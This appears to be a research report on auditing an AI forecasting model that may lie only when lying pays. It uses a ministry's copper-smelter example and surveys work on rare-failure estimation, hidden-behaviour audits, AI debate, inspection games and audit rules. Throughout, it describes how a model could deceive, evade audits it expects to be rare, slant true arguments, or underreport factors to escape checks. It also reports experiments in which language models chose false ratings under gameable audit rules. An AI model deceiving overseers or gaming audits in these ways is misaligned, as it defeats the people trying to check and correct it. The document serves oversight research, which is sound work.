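*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to whole answers. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when it answered each request 10,000 times, with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Angell and colleagues then sampled from an altered version of each model that produced harmful answers more readily, and corrected for the alteration.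 Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000.

The saving is large, but the method needs access to the model's weights and a judge that recognises the behaviour. Angell and colleagues used a language model as the judge and say it can make mistakes. A harmful answer to a harmful request is also much easier to recognise than a knowingly false forecast. If the judge can't tell lies from honest errors, the method will give a precise estimate of how often the model is wrong rather than how often it lies.

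The altered model also has to produce the same kinds of failure as the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that if the altered model rarely produces one kind, the estimate can be badly wrong even though the sampling finds more failures overall. If the altered model lied often about rainfall but seldom about copper, the ministry would learn little from it about the smelter. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling* avoids this problem by sampling from the original model and devoting more of the budget to partly written answers that seem to be heading towards the rare behaviour.

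In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) don't need an altered model or access to the weights. They approach the rare event in steps, for instance by finding the most extreme 10% of cases, then the most extreme 10% of cases like those. Three such steps reach an event with a probability of one in 1,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models give extremely long answers. Length increases gradually, so each step can select longer answers than the last, but it isn't obvious what could be measured this way to find a lie about a smelter.

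This research also fits conditional honesty poorly. Asking the same question 10,000 times helps if the model lies at random, but a model that follows the threshold rule always lies about the smelter and never about rainfall. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes estimating how often rare outputs occur from studying what they look like. The ministry needs to know what the false answers look like at least as much as how often they occur, because it has to know which questions the model lies about.

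### Conditions missing from the test

Jones and colleagues assume that the test questions and the questions in use come from the same distribution. That assumption can fail for a conditionally honest model, because the questions it would answer falsely may be rarer in the test than in use.

The easiest questions to check are often ones where the model would gain nothing by lying. Suppose the ministry tests its model on 10,000 questions from past years because it already knows the answers. Some are about smelters, but the government approved or rejected those long ago, so the model's answers can't change how much copper they produce. A model that notices this has no reason to lie. Its defection rate on the test is zero, so it will pass whether the ministry asks 10,000 questions or ten million.

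Wu and Hilton suggest a method for deceptive alignment, the extreme version of this problem. They would sample from a distribution broad enough to give every possible real question some probability, and estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic. To avoid false positives, a catastrophe must be defined so strictly that the model couldn't cause one by accident. So the method won't work for the smelter, because any forecaster can get one smelter wrong by accident.

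Even small differences between the test and real use can matter. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to trick the models under test. For one request, the most effective of 25 rewordings raised the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A test with only the original wording would have made Phi-4 look almost perfectly safe on that request.

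In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well an investigator can find a hidden tendency in a model. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and not to admit it. An AI investigator then examined each model and submitted up to ten guesses about its behaviour. The guesses included the right answer 35.5% of the time when the investigator used only ordinary conversation, and 58.0% of the time when it also had the best additional tool, which generated many varied prompts.

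When the investigator could also read the results of a standard set of test scenarios, its overall success rate fell slightly to 30.9%. It identified models that defer too much to users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17, but a planted concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Sheshadri and colleagues say that the standard scenarios cover a fairly narrow range and mostly involve opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. These success rates describe a long investigation of a whole model rather than a check of one answer, so they aren't values of d. But they are a reason to doubt that a standard test would cover something as specific as a goal about copper.

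### Answers nobody can check yet

Even the best auditor can't check some answers when they are given. It may take years to learn whether a smelter covers its costs. Suppose the ministry audits 200 forecasts a year and each takes five years to resolve. After 20 years it will have 3,000 resolved audits, but it will have long since replaced the model that made the first forecasts.

An average value of d can also be misleading when some answers are hard to check. Suppose auditors recognise 90% of lies on nine tenths of the questions, but only 5% on the rest, which are about the distant future. The average d is about 0.82, and at that value the ministry would need about 3,700 audits for a 95% chance of finding a defection when e = 0.1%. But if the model lies only about the distant future, d is effectively 0.05, and the ministry needs about 60,000 audits.

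The ministry can shorten the wait by asking for the reasoning behind a forecast. The smelter's profits depend on the price of electricity, the quality of the ore, the cost of construction and many other things, and an economist can look up some of these today. If the forecast rests on 20 claims about such things and only one is false, an economist who has time to check one at random has a 5% chance of picking the false one. An honest critic who knew where the error was could point to it, and the economist would then only have to judge that claim.

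Buhl and colleagues' safety case uses debate for training, where one of the two AI systems acts as this critic in front of the judge. If debate works, it raises d for exactly the answers the judge couldn't check alone.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a mathematical version of debate. The debaters dispute whether a long computation, which may draw on human judgement, would output yes with a probability of at least two thirds. One debater claims that it would and states the probability of each next step. The other can accept or challenge each statement, and if there is a challenge, the judge checks only the disputed step.

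Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed in 2024 that when the claim is true, the first debater has an honest strategy that wins at least two thirds of the time, whatever the opponent does. For audits, this result is more about false alarms than detection, because it limits how often an honest answer loses. By itself it would allow the false alarm rate f to be as high as one third, though repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict would lower that.

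Their own results concern what a debater can still do when the verdict is correct. They consider a debater who shifts every stated probability slightly in a direction that depends on a hidden fact. If the shifts are small enough, no single one justifies a challenge, and the debater's chance of winning barely changes. Over many steps, though, the shifts can reveal a great deal about the hidden fact. In their example, a debater proves that a bridge is unsafe while choosing evidence that also points to neglected maintenance. The ministry's model could likewise win a debate by correctly showing that one smelter would lose money, while choosing arguments that steer officials towards another. Nothing it said would be false, so this wouldn't count as a defection and would go uncaught even with a perfect d.

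Holland and colleagues reduce the problem by letting the opponent challenge the average shift over many steps. The more steps the check covers, the smaller the shift it can detect, just as 155 forecasts can show a slant that one can't. Covering four times as many steps halves the smallest shift it can detect. Against an honest opponent, a debater who shifts the probabilities by more than that amount wins at most one time in 150, while one who doesn't shift them still wins a true claim at least 60% of the time. This method requires more work from the judge.

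These are theorems about an idealised debate, and the paper includes no experiments with language models or human judges, so it doesn't show how much debate would raise d in practice. The theorems also rest on two assumptions that matter for the ministry. The computation's final answer must not be too sensitive to small changes in individual judgements, and human judgement must act as an oracle, which the debaters and judge can consult repeatedly and which gives an independent answer each time. Economists asked repeatedly to forecast copper prices ten years ahead will mostly give the same guess, and if that guess is wrong, a debate will settle on it too.

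The guarantees against shifted probabilities also require an honest opponent. If the ministry used a second copy of its own model as the opponent, both debaters would have the goal of more copper, and the second would have no reason to challenge a false forecast that got the smelter built.

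## Whether the auditor will keep auditing

So far this report has assumed that the ministry keeps to its chosen audit rate however few lies the audits find, but in practice it may not. Every check of a forecast takes an economist's time, and after a year of clean results the audit office will be tempted to stop checking. A model that expects this risks less by lying, so the audit rate and the defection rate depend on each other.

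Game theorists call this situation an inspection game, and have used it to study arms control, tax audits and fare evasion. One player decides whether to follow a rule. The other decides, without knowing the first player's choice, whether to pay for an inspection. In the version that Agarwal and colleagues apply to language models, the solver is the model that answers. It gets r_A for an answer that passes an audit or escapes one, and r_M, which can be negative, for an answer that an audit finds misaligned. Its temptation, Ω, is the extra utility of a misaligned answer. With perfect audits (d = 1), Ω is the gain G and the gap between reward and punishment, r_A − r_M, is the loss L, as before. The auditor has payoffs too:

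- r_catch is the auditor's reward for catching a misaligned answer.
- r_fp is the auditor's penalty for auditing an answer that was fine.
- r_audit is the cost of any audit.

Suppose the ministry's model has a temptation of 1, and gets 5 for an answer that passes and −5 for a lie that an audit exposes. The audit office gets 100 for each lie it catches and loses 1 per audit, with no further penalty for auditing honest answers. If the model always lies and the office never audits, the office would gain 99 per answer by auditing, so it starts. Once it audits everything, the model gets −5 + 1 = −4 for a lie and 5 for an honest answer, so it becomes honest. The office then loses 1 per audit and catches no lies, so it stops. Without audits, the model gets 6 for a lie and 5 for an honest answer, so it goes back to lying. For any pair of fixed choices, either the model or the office does better by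 switching.

Agarwal and colleagues list what would have to change for one of these pairs to be stable. Honesty without audits is stable only if there is no temptation. Lying without audits is stable only if catching a lie is worth no more than an audit costs. Lying under constant audits is stable if the temptation is at least as large as the gap. Honesty under constant audits is stable only if auditing an honest answer costs nothing. An automatic check may come close to that, but an economist's report does not.

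### The mixed equilibrium

The remaining possibility is that both sides mix their choices. Honesty and lying are worth the same to the model at the break-even audit rate, which in these symbols is

a = Ω/(r_A − r_M).

The model mixes honest answers and lies only at exactly this audit rate, because it would always be honest at a higher rate and always lie at a lower one.

Let p be the share of answers that are honest. The office's expected payoff from an audit is (1 − p) × r_catch − p × r_fp − r_audit, and its payoff from not auditing is zero. The two are equal when

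p = (r_catch − r_audit)/(r_catch + r_fp).

In the example, the office audits 10% of answers and the model answers honestly 99% of the time. Neither can do better by changing only its own rate.

If the gains from lying vary, the model doesn't need to choose at random which 1% of questions to lie on. In the earlier example, the share of outputs with a gain above g is 1/g², and the model loses 1,000 if exposed. The office still breaks even when 1% of answers are lies, which happens when the model lies on every question where it gains more than 10 and on no others. The model uses this threshold when its chance of being caught is 1%. If the office can't tell which questions are valuable to the model, each answer still looks to it as if it has a 1% chance of being a lie.

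### The paradox of penalties

Suppose the ministry makes the penalty harsher, so that the gap between reward and punishment widens from 10 to 100, while the temptation stays at 1. The first formula then gives an audit rate of 1%, down from 10%. The second formula contains neither the temptation nor the penalty, so 99% of answers are still honest.

The harsher penalty makes lying less attractive at first. The model lies less, so the office finds that its audits are no longer worthwhile and runs fewer of them. It keeps cutting back until lying is as attractive as it was before, when the model faces a 1% chance of losing 100 instead of a 10% chance of losing 10. Becker's calculation gave a different answer because it held the probability of being caught fixed.

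Ten of every 1,000 answers are lies, however many the office audits. Each year the office used to audit 100 answers and expose about one lie. It now audits ten a year and exposes about one lie every ten years. The ministry saves the cost of 90 audits a year, but slightly more lies get through, and the ministry has almost no exposed lies to use in training.

Rauhut suggests in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (2009) that this could explain why many field studies have not found that harsher punishment reduces crime. In *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (2015), Rauhut calls the general pattern the strategic incentive effect, meaning that each side's incentives affect only the other side's behaviour.

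A ministry that wants more honesty has to change the auditor's payoffs. If it raises the reward for a catch from 100 to 1,000, lies fall from 1% of answers to 0.1%, and the audit rate stays at 10%. If it instead fines the auditor 10 for every audit of an honest answer, perhaps to spare the model's users needless delays, the share of lies rises to 10%. Better detection also reduces lying. When an audit exposes only a quarter of the lies it checks, auditing is worthwhile only if lies are four times as common, so 4% of answers are lies. Raising the detection probability d to 1 cuts this to 1%, which no penalty on the model could do.

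The two sides may also never settle at these rates. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the mixed equilibrium is generally not a stable attractor, so a solver and an auditor that both learn from experience may circle around it instead of moving towards it. A run of honest answers leads to fewer audits, which lead to more lies, which bring the audits back. A ministry that looked only at the honest part of the cycle could mistakenly conclude that it had solved the problem.

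### Inspection games with people

*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) reports a laboratory test of the paradox with 196 people in Leipzig. Participants first earned money in a quiz. Half of them could then steal from one another, while each of the others could pay to inspect one potential thief. A theft earned the thief 5 points and cost the victim 10. An inspection cost 5 points and earned 10 if it exposed a theft. The penalty for a caught thief was 6 points in one block of 15 rounds and 25 in the other.

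The same reasoning as above predicts that people will steal half the time under either penalty, because the inspector's cost is half the reward. Inspections should fall from 83% to 20% as the penalty rises. The table compares these predictions with the range containing the middle half of the round-by-round averages.

| | Predicted | Observed, mild penalty first | Observed, harsh penalty first |
|---|---|---|---|
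| Theft, mild penalty | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Theft, harsh penalty | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Inspection, mild penalty | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspection, harsh penalty | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

The harsher penalty reduced inspections, but by much less than the theory predicted, and it also reduced theft. Rauhut and Junker attribute this to limits on people's strategic reasoning. In their simulations, fully rational agents produced large swings around the predicted rates, while agents whose decisions were about half random produced rates like those of the participants. Rauhut and Junker acknowledge that the simulation results depend on the kind of randomness they assumed, so the simulations are weaker evidence than the experiment.

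If this explanation is right, the ministry can't count on the same benefit from harsher penalties. A model that reasons about the audit office better than the participants reasoned about their inspectors could bring the outcome closer to the paradox. But an office that is slow to cut its audits acts partly as if it had promised to continue them, which helps deterrence even if the office didn't intend it.

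The experiment also gives a reason to doubt exact thresholds. Under the harsh penalty, people inspected more often than the 20% at which theft breaks even. At an inspection rate of 31%, thieves lost an average of 2.75 points per theft, yet people still stole a third to a half of the time. They had to learn the inspection rate from experience, so an announced rate might have deterred them better. But a ministry that audits just above the break-even rate is relying on people to respond to the threshold more precisely than these participants did.

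An inspector who deals repeatedly with the same person has other ways to encourage honesty. In *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2016), an employee chose whether to work or shirk while an employer chose whether to inspect. An inspection cost the employer 15 points and saved a wage of 20 if it caught the employee shirking. In a single round, theory predicts that employers inspect 75% of the time and employees shirk 75% of the time. In the repeated game, employers inspected 70% of the time, but employees shirked only about 46% of the time.

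Some employers could also spend up to 5 points after a round to punish or reward the employee, who lost or gained three times that amount. When employers could do this only after an inspection, shirking fell to 29% with either punishments or rewards, but employers inspected less often with punishments. When they could do it without inspecting, rewards reduced shirking to 15%, while punishments worked no better than before. A selfish employer in a one-off game would never pay for either, so these results depend on people expecting to meet again or caring about more than their own earnings.

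The ministry could only partly copy this. The employers could tell from their earnings whether the employee had worked, so they could reward honest work without paying for an inspection. The ministry often can't tell an honest smelter forecast from a false one until years later, so if it rewarded every answer that looked good, it would also reward successful lies.

It also matters who receives a fine and who pays a bonus. *Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) starts from the prediction that fines for breaking the rules deter people, while bonuses for keeping them encourage violations. If the inspector collects the fine and pays the bonus, this prediction follows from the same reasoning as the paradox, even though the two may look inconsistent. For the employer who pays 15 to inspect and saves a wage of 20 by catching a shirker, also collecting a fine of 10 lowers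 the predicted rate of shirking from 75% to 50%. If the employer instead has to pay a bonus of 10 whenever an inspection finds the employee working, inspections become less attractive and the predicted rate rises to 83%. In the paper's experiment, fines did deter violations.

Retraining a dishonest model is not a fine in this sense, because the audit office gains nothing from it. To get the same effect, the ministry would have to pay the office for exposing a lie.

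### Committing to an audit rate

The paradox arises because the office audits less when the model lies less. This no longer happens if the office commits to an audit rate in advance and the model knows it.

With a temptation of 1 and a gap of 10, an announced audit rate of 11% makes a lie worth 1 − 0.11 × 10 = −0.1, so the model does better by always answering honestly. Without the commitment, the office audited 10% of answers and the model lied in 1% of them. Committing to one more percentage point of auditing therefore removes all the lies. If the gap is 100, a rate of 1.1% is enough. With the commitment, harsher penalties let the ministry audit less without getting more lies, as Becker expected.

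Game theorists call an inspector's advance commitment to a strategy inspector leadership. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats inspection as an extension of statistical testing in which the inspected party can manipulate the data to hide a violation. It shows that leadership applies naturally to such games. *Recursive inspection games* (Von Stengel, 2016) studies an inspector with a limited number of inspections to spread over time. The inspector commits to the same randomised schedule he would use without commitment, but the inspected party then obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain, instead of mixing legal and illegal acts. Commitment can therefore improve behaviour without additional inspections.

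The phrase "as long as inspections remain" is a warning for the ministry. If the model can tell the office has used up its budget for the year, the promise of inspections no longer deters it.

False alarms complicate the result but needn't overturn it. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) considers inspections over time in which the inspector may wrongly accuse an honest party. It finds that, under reasonable assumptions, the inspected party follows the rules if the inspector announces the procedure beforehand. The chapter *Inspector Leadership* adds that, in practice, inspected parties behave legally in the vast majority of cases. That fits an announced policy better than a game in which both sides keep randomising, though people and states also have other reasons to obey.

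When the gains vary, commitment reduces lying but doesn't end it. In the example with 1/g² stakes and a loss of 1,000, committing to a catch probability of 2% would cut the defection rate from 1% to 0.25%. But each audit would then cost the office 1 and bring an expected reward of only 0.25. The office therefore loses more by honouring a commitment that deters more lying.

### What makes a commitment believable

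An announcement alone changes little if the office can quietly stop auditing afterwards. A model that understands the office's incentives will expect it to stop, and will ignore the announcement. The ministry therefore has to make it hard for the office to stop, or give it a reason to continue. It could set aside money in advance that the office can spend only on audits, and publish a record of completed audits that an outside body checks.

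How the ministry pays the auditor also matters. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* analyses an authority that delegates monitoring to an agent and sees only how many offenders the agent detects, not how hard the agent looked or how many offences took place. If several levels of monitoring would produce the same number of detections, the authority can get the agent to choose only the lowest of them.

The ministry could easily face this problem. With the 1/g² stakes and a loss of 1,000, a catch probability of 0.2% gives a threshold of 2, so the model lies in 25% of its answers and audits expose 500 lies per million answers. A catch probability of 0.05% lowers the threshold to 0.5. Every lie gains the model at least 1, so it lies every time, and audits again expose 500. An office paid for each lie it catches earns the same in both cases, but auditing at the lower rate costs it a quarter as much.

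*Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* also finds that a higher expected punishment can weaken deterrence, because it lowers the maximum level of monitoring the authority can induce from the agent. These results reverse for an agent who strongly wants to prevent crime for its own sake. The authority can then induce only high levels of monitoring.

One remedy is to pay the office for audits it can prove it carried out, rather than for lies it finds. Another is to plant known false answers among those the office receives and pay it for finding them. If a catch is worth 100 and an audit costs 1, the office gains by auditing even when the model never lies, provided that slightly more than 1% of the answers are planted and the office can't recognise them without an audit. The planted answers also give the ministry an estimate of d.

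The model must also know about the audits. In *Opening the Black Box*, Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) ran an experiment with 675 people in groups of three. One member of each group could take 1,500 points intended for the German Red Cross. Another chose the probability of detection, from 25% to 85%, and higher probabilities cost more. The potential thief saw the penalty but not this probability.

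When a participant had chosen the penalty, enforcers tended to monitor more when it was harsher, the opposite of what the paradox predicts. There was no such link when a computer had drawn the penalty at random. The evidence is thin for the harshest penalty, which participants chose in only four groups. Still, it suggests that some human auditors would take a harsher penalty as a sign that the matter is serious rather than as permission to relax.

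The potential thieves didn't anticipate the extra monitoring. About 34% expected more detection when the penalty was higher and 33% expected less, so on average their estimates barely changed. They stole less under harsher penalties, but the extra monitoring could add little to deterrence while they didn't know about it. Friehe and colleagues conclude that a harsher penalty may need to come with credible, visible information about enforcement.

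This gives the ministry a reason to show the model records of past audits as well as announce an audit rate. The model may still doubt both, for the same reasons it may doubt a promised payment.

### Training a solver and an auditor together

Agarwal and colleagues let the auditor keep responding to the solver instead of making it commit, and they adjust the rewards of both during training. Language models learn gradually, so a program that keeps adjusting the rewards might hold the pair near the best outcome, in which the solver behaves well and the auditor seldom needs to check.

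They tested this on programming problems with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters. The solver either wrote a Python program or abstained. The auditor read the program and either wrote one test intended to expose a bug or abstained. A separate set of tests determined whether the program was correct.

Training had 80 stages. In each one, reinforcement learning updated the solver and then the auditor under one of eight sets of rewards. A controller then scored the pair on problems held out from training and chose the rewards for the next stage. It favoured sets that had recently scored well, but continued to try sets whose scores were less certain. The pair scored 1 for a correct program that the auditor left alone, 0.5 for a wrong program it caught, 0.1 for an abstention, −0.3 for a correct program it flagged, and −1 for a wrong program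 it missed.

Agarwal and colleagues compared this with two pairs trained on fixed rewards and with a solver trained alone for the same number of update steps. The false-solution rate is the share of all attempts, including abstentions, that produced a wrong program.

| Training method | False-solution rate on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Before training with adaptive rewards | 0.619 |
| After training with adaptive rewards | 0.286 |
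| Fixed rewards, right or wrong only | 0.608 |
| Fixed rewards, default set | 0.598 |
| Solver trained alone | 0.622 |

The final rate with adaptive rewards is 52% lower than with the best alternative. On 400 problems from a second benchmark, LiveCodeBench, the adaptively trained solver had a false-solution rate of 0.568, compared with 0.840 for the pair whose fixed rewards depended only on whether the program was correct.

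Part of this improvement came from answering less often. On LiveCodeBench, the adaptively trained solver was the most reliable when it attempted a problem, but it abstained much more and solved fewer problems than the solver from that fixed-reward pair. By the experimenters' scoring, it did worse there than even the untrained model. They attribute this to a balance between attempting and abstaining that suited the training problems but not the new ones. Abstaining can be the right choice for a model that doesn't know the answer, but a ministry that needs a freight forecast by the afternoon is worse off each time the model abstains.

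Each method also had only one training run, so the confidence intervals cover variation between problems but not between training runs. The choice of problems alone is unlikely to explain a difference as large as 0.286 against about 0.6, but the effect could still be much smaller in further runs.

The experiment is better evidence about training than about conditional honesty. A wrong program is usually a mistake, and nothing in the test shows that the solver knew the program was wrong. Agarwal and colleagues also use "incentive" in a sense that doesn't require reasoning about rewards, so the solver need not have feared being caught. The result therefore supports correction by training, at least where automatic tests can establish the truth.

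It also leaves the paradox untested, because its main comparison was between adaptive and fixed rewards. To test the paradox, an experimenter would have to raise only the solver's penalty and see whether the auditor checked less while the solver's honesty stayed the same. Repeating the test with the audit rate held just above break-even would show whether commitment works on models as it should in theory.

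## Random, targeted and foreseeable audits

A ministry that has committed to a number of audits must still decide which answers to check. If it audits every answer at the same rate, that rate must be high enough to deter a lie about a smelter, which is far higher than the rate needed to deter a lie about freight.

Suppose that 900 of the year's 1,000 questions are about routine matters such as freight, where a false answer would gain the model 2. The other 100 are about investments such as smelters, where it would gain 20. Exposure costs the model 100, the checks come after use, and an audit exposes 80% of the lies it meets. A lie on a question of kind i is worth Gᵢ − aᵢdL to the model, so the break-even audit rate for that kind is

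aᵢ = Gᵢ/(dL).

This gives audit rates of 2.5% for routine questions and 25% for investment questions, or about 48 audits a year. A single rate for all questions would have to be 25%, or 250 audits a year. If the ministry spread 48 audits evenly, it would do more than enough to deter routine lies, but an investment lie would still be worth about 16 to the model.

Rates set this way make a false answer equally unattractive on every kind of question. Kinds of question where lying brings a higher gain get more audits, and so do kinds that are harder to check. If the economist could expose only 40% of investment lies, the ministry would have to audit half of all investment answers. If the economist could expose only 15%, even auditing every investment answer wouldn't be enough.

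*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) derives a similar rule for an auditor who can't deter every violation. Its main example is a hospital that audits its employees' access to patients' records. The hospital commits to a probability of checking each possible target, and an employee who knows these probabilities chooses the target whose violation benefits them most. Except in some extreme cases, the hospital's best strategy is to check each other target either never or just often enough to make it exactly as attractive as the chosen one. Any further checks would be more useful on the chosen target.

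For example, suppose the ministry can check only one of three forecasts, and a check always detects a lie. A lie would gain the model 10 on a smelter, 6 on a power station and 2 on freight, and being caught would subtract 10. The ministry does best to check the smelter forecast 70% of the time and the power station forecast 30% of the time. A lie on either is then worth 3 to the model on average. A lie on freight is worth only 2 even with no checks, so the ministry can leave that forecast unchecked. If each forecast had an equal chance of being checked, the smelter lie would be worth 6.7 on average.

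The rule also has to cover different lies that serve the same purpose. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's lending example, the break-even detection rate is 20% for faked assets and 15% for faked income. If the lender checks only assets, the applicant fakes income instead. The ministry's model might get the smelter built with a false forecast of copper prices, electricity prices or construction costs, so the ministry has to make all three lies unattractive. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that finding the best allocation of inspections can be computationally very hard when people can cheat through overlapping sets of features and the number of inspections is capped. The problem becomes tractable if the auditor can buy more inspections at a set price.

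### Ties and small budgets

At exactly the break-even audit rate, the model has no reason to prefer honesty. Blocki and colleagues settle such ties in the auditor's favour, while Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) settle them against the auditor in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*. Das and colleagues study people who each claim to belong to some category, such as applicants for a US benefit that goes only to people with less than $2,000 in countable assets. Once the auditor has announced an audit rate for each claim, several patterns of honesty and lying may be stable, meaning that nobody gains by changing their own claim. They judge the rates by the stable pattern that is worst for the auditor, which they call the worst-case equilibrium.

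In one of their examples, half the people belong in a category that pays 1 and half in a category that pays 2. Falsely claiming the higher payment costs 4 if an audit exposes it, and each audit costs the auditor 1. If 25% of higher claims are audited, a false claim is worth 2 − 0.25 × 4 = 1, the same as honestly claiming the lower payment. Just above 25%, everyone is honest and the auditor's payoff is almost 1.875. At exactly 25%, everyone might claim the higher payment, and the payoff falls to 0.25. No rate is best, because any rate above 25% could be lowered slightly and still keep everyone honest. The ministry should therefore set its audit rate above the break-even rate.

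Das and colleagues also give the audit rate that leaves a false claim worth a chosen amount u, which is the payment minus u, divided by the penalty. In the ministry's terms, this is (Gᵢ − u)/(dL), and any kind of question with a gain below u needs no audits. An auditor with a fixed budget can use this formula to make the largest remaining temptation as small as possible, a method called water-filling. The auditor first adds audits for the most tempting lie until it is no more tempting than the next, then adds them for both, and so on.

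Suppose the ministry can run only 30 audits instead of 48. Water-filling uses 22.5 of them to reduce the value of an investment lie from 20 to 2, then spreads the other 7.5 over all 1,000 questions, which leaves every lie worth 1.4. A model with a mild reluctance to lie, worth 1.5 to it, would then answer every question honestly, but a model with no such reluctance would lie on all 1,000. In that second case, the ministry would do better to use slightly more than 25 audits on investments, which deters all 100 investment lies, and accept that the model will lie about freight.

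When there are too few audits to remove the temptation to lie, making that temptation equal everywhere makes sense only if what remains is small enough for something else to outweigh it. Otherwise, the ministry should use its audits to protect the answers where lies do the most harm. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti similarly find that the best audit that limited resources allow can leave some cheating in place, so remaining cheating doesn't show that the audit has failed.

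With a very small budget, even the choice of targets may not matter. Below a certain number of audits in Das and colleagues' model, it is a stable outcome for everyone to claim the highest-paying category, whatever the auditor does. Auditing only that category is then optimal for the auditor, but it only brings in penalties and makes nobody honest. The ministry collects no such penalties, so it would get even less from these audits.

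### When the answers decide the audits

The ministry could also set its audit rates after seeing the answers. If unusually many forecasts favoured new smelters, it could audit more of them. Das and colleagues call such a policy adaptive and prove that, where each audit has a cost, it does no better for the auditor than the best fixed rates. People respond only to the rates they end up facing, so whatever pattern of claims an adaptive policy produces, some set of fixed rates could produce it too.

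The proof assumes a population so large that no one person's claim affects the totals. It also assumes that the auditor knows how common each true category is, and that penalties don't grow proportionally faster than payments from one category to the next. A fine equal to the payment plus a fixed fee meets this last condition. The ministry's case doesn't fit the first assumption, because one model gives all 1,000 answers and can take into account how each one affects later audit rates. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether adaptive audits would help or hurt the ministry.

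An auditor who doesn't know how common each category is can still learn good audit rates by trying different ones. Das and colleagues give a learning method whose average shortfall per round has an upper bound that halves when the number of rounds quadruples. But the method assumes that people respond to each round's rates without considering later rounds, so a model that thinks ahead could mislead it.

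A more serious problem arises when the model can reduce its chance of an audit by changing what it reports. Suppose the ministry asks the model which considerations mattered most to a smelter forecast and checks the ones it names. The model then has a reason to leave out any consideration that would fail a check.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, using questions whose inputs divide into separate factors, such as the numbers in an arithmetic problem. A model answers the question and then rates each factor's influence on its answer from 0 to 1. An auditor checks a rating by changing that factor three times and counting how often the answer changes. The model's score for each audited factor is minus the squared difference between the rating and the measured influence. This is a proper scoring rule, but it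 reliably rewards honesty only if the rating doesn't affect what gets audited.

Three tests give only a rough measurement, so even honest ratings lose points. If changing a factor changes the answer half the time, then when the auditor checks that factor, an honest rating of 0.5 loses about 0.08 on average and a false rating of 0 loses about 0.33. But if the auditor checks factors in proportion to their ratings, it never checks a factor rated 0, so the false rating loses nothing.

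Zhang and colleagues measured these influences for five Qwen and DeepSeek language models, using 200 questions from each of four benchmarks. They then had a simulated agent calculate the ratings that would score best under each audit rule.

| Audit rule | Rated truthfully | Falsely rated 0 | Rated too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the ratings | 63.1% | 36.9% | 0% |
| Same, with a bonus for reporting factors | 36.5% | 0.4% | 63.1% |
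| Independent of the ratings | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The 63.1% in the first row makes proportional audits look better than they are. A rating of 0 is truthful for a factor that has no influence, and the agent probably gave nearly all its truthful ratings to such factors. The bonus was meant to stop the agent from leaving things out, but it mostly rewarded exaggerating factors that didn't matter.

The auditor can still target some audits. When Zhang and colleagues reserved 10% of the audit budget for factors chosen without regard to the ratings, the agent rated about 98% of factors truthfully. Reserving part of the budget this way doesn't change the total number of audits.

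A floor of 10% won't always be enough. Suppose only one of five factors has any influence, and changing it changes the answer two thirds of the time. By Zhang and colleagues' formula, honest ratings score better than rating every factor 0 only if the floor is above about 45%. With 30 tests per factor instead of three, the measurement is more accurate and a floor of about 8% is enough. If measurement error lowers honest subjects' scores, the auditor needs a larger floor or better measurements.

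Zhang and colleagues also had the five language models choose from a list of possible reports, including the truth and a report that rated everything 0. When the list showed the expected reward for each report, the models overwhelmingly chose to rate everything 0 under proportional audits and to tell the truth under independent ones. When they knew only the audit rule and had to work out the rewards themselves, they adapted to it much less and chose the truth much less often. In both cases the instructions told them to maximise their reward, so the test measures how well they can follow an incentive but doesn't show whether they would pursue one of their own.

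In a further test over many rounds, models saw their past scores and left out more under proportional audits. The effect was clearer in the two strongest models. Zhang and colleagues treat this as evidence of the effect's direction, not its size.

Models also gave false ratings without being offered a reward. One question described an engineering interview in which Helen did badly on the maths and John did well, and asked who was good at maths. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered John, but changing the candidates' gender changed its answer. The model had given identity a rating of 0, so proportional audits would never have checked that rating. The false rating may not have been a defection, because a model can be wrong about what influences its answers.

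### Which answers are safe to target

The equalising rule avoids this problem when the ministry sets audit rates by the kind of question, because the ministry chooses the questions. The ministry can sometimes also set rates by the answer. Das and colleagues' auditor checks high-paying claims most often, which works because anyone who makes a lower claim to avoid the audit also gives up the higher payment. Similarly, the ministry can audit forecasts that favour a smelter more often than forecasts that oppose one, because a model that wants more copper gains nothing by opposing a smelter to avoid an audit.

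But this only works if the ministry is right about the model's goal. A model that wanted less copper would lie by opposing profitable smelters, and the ministry rarely checks answers that oppose smelters. Because the goal is hidden, the ministry should also audit some answers of every kind.

It should do the same if it uses an automatic screen to decide which answers an economist sees. In an earlier example, an auditor flagged 1,089 of 100,000 answers, and only 90 of them were defections. Suppose that auditor is the automatic screen, and the ministry's economists have time to review 200 of the flagged answers, chosen at random. They would see about 17 defections, compared with an average of 0.2 in 200 answers drawn at random from all 100,000. If the screen flagged half as many honest answers and the same 90 defections, they would see about 31.

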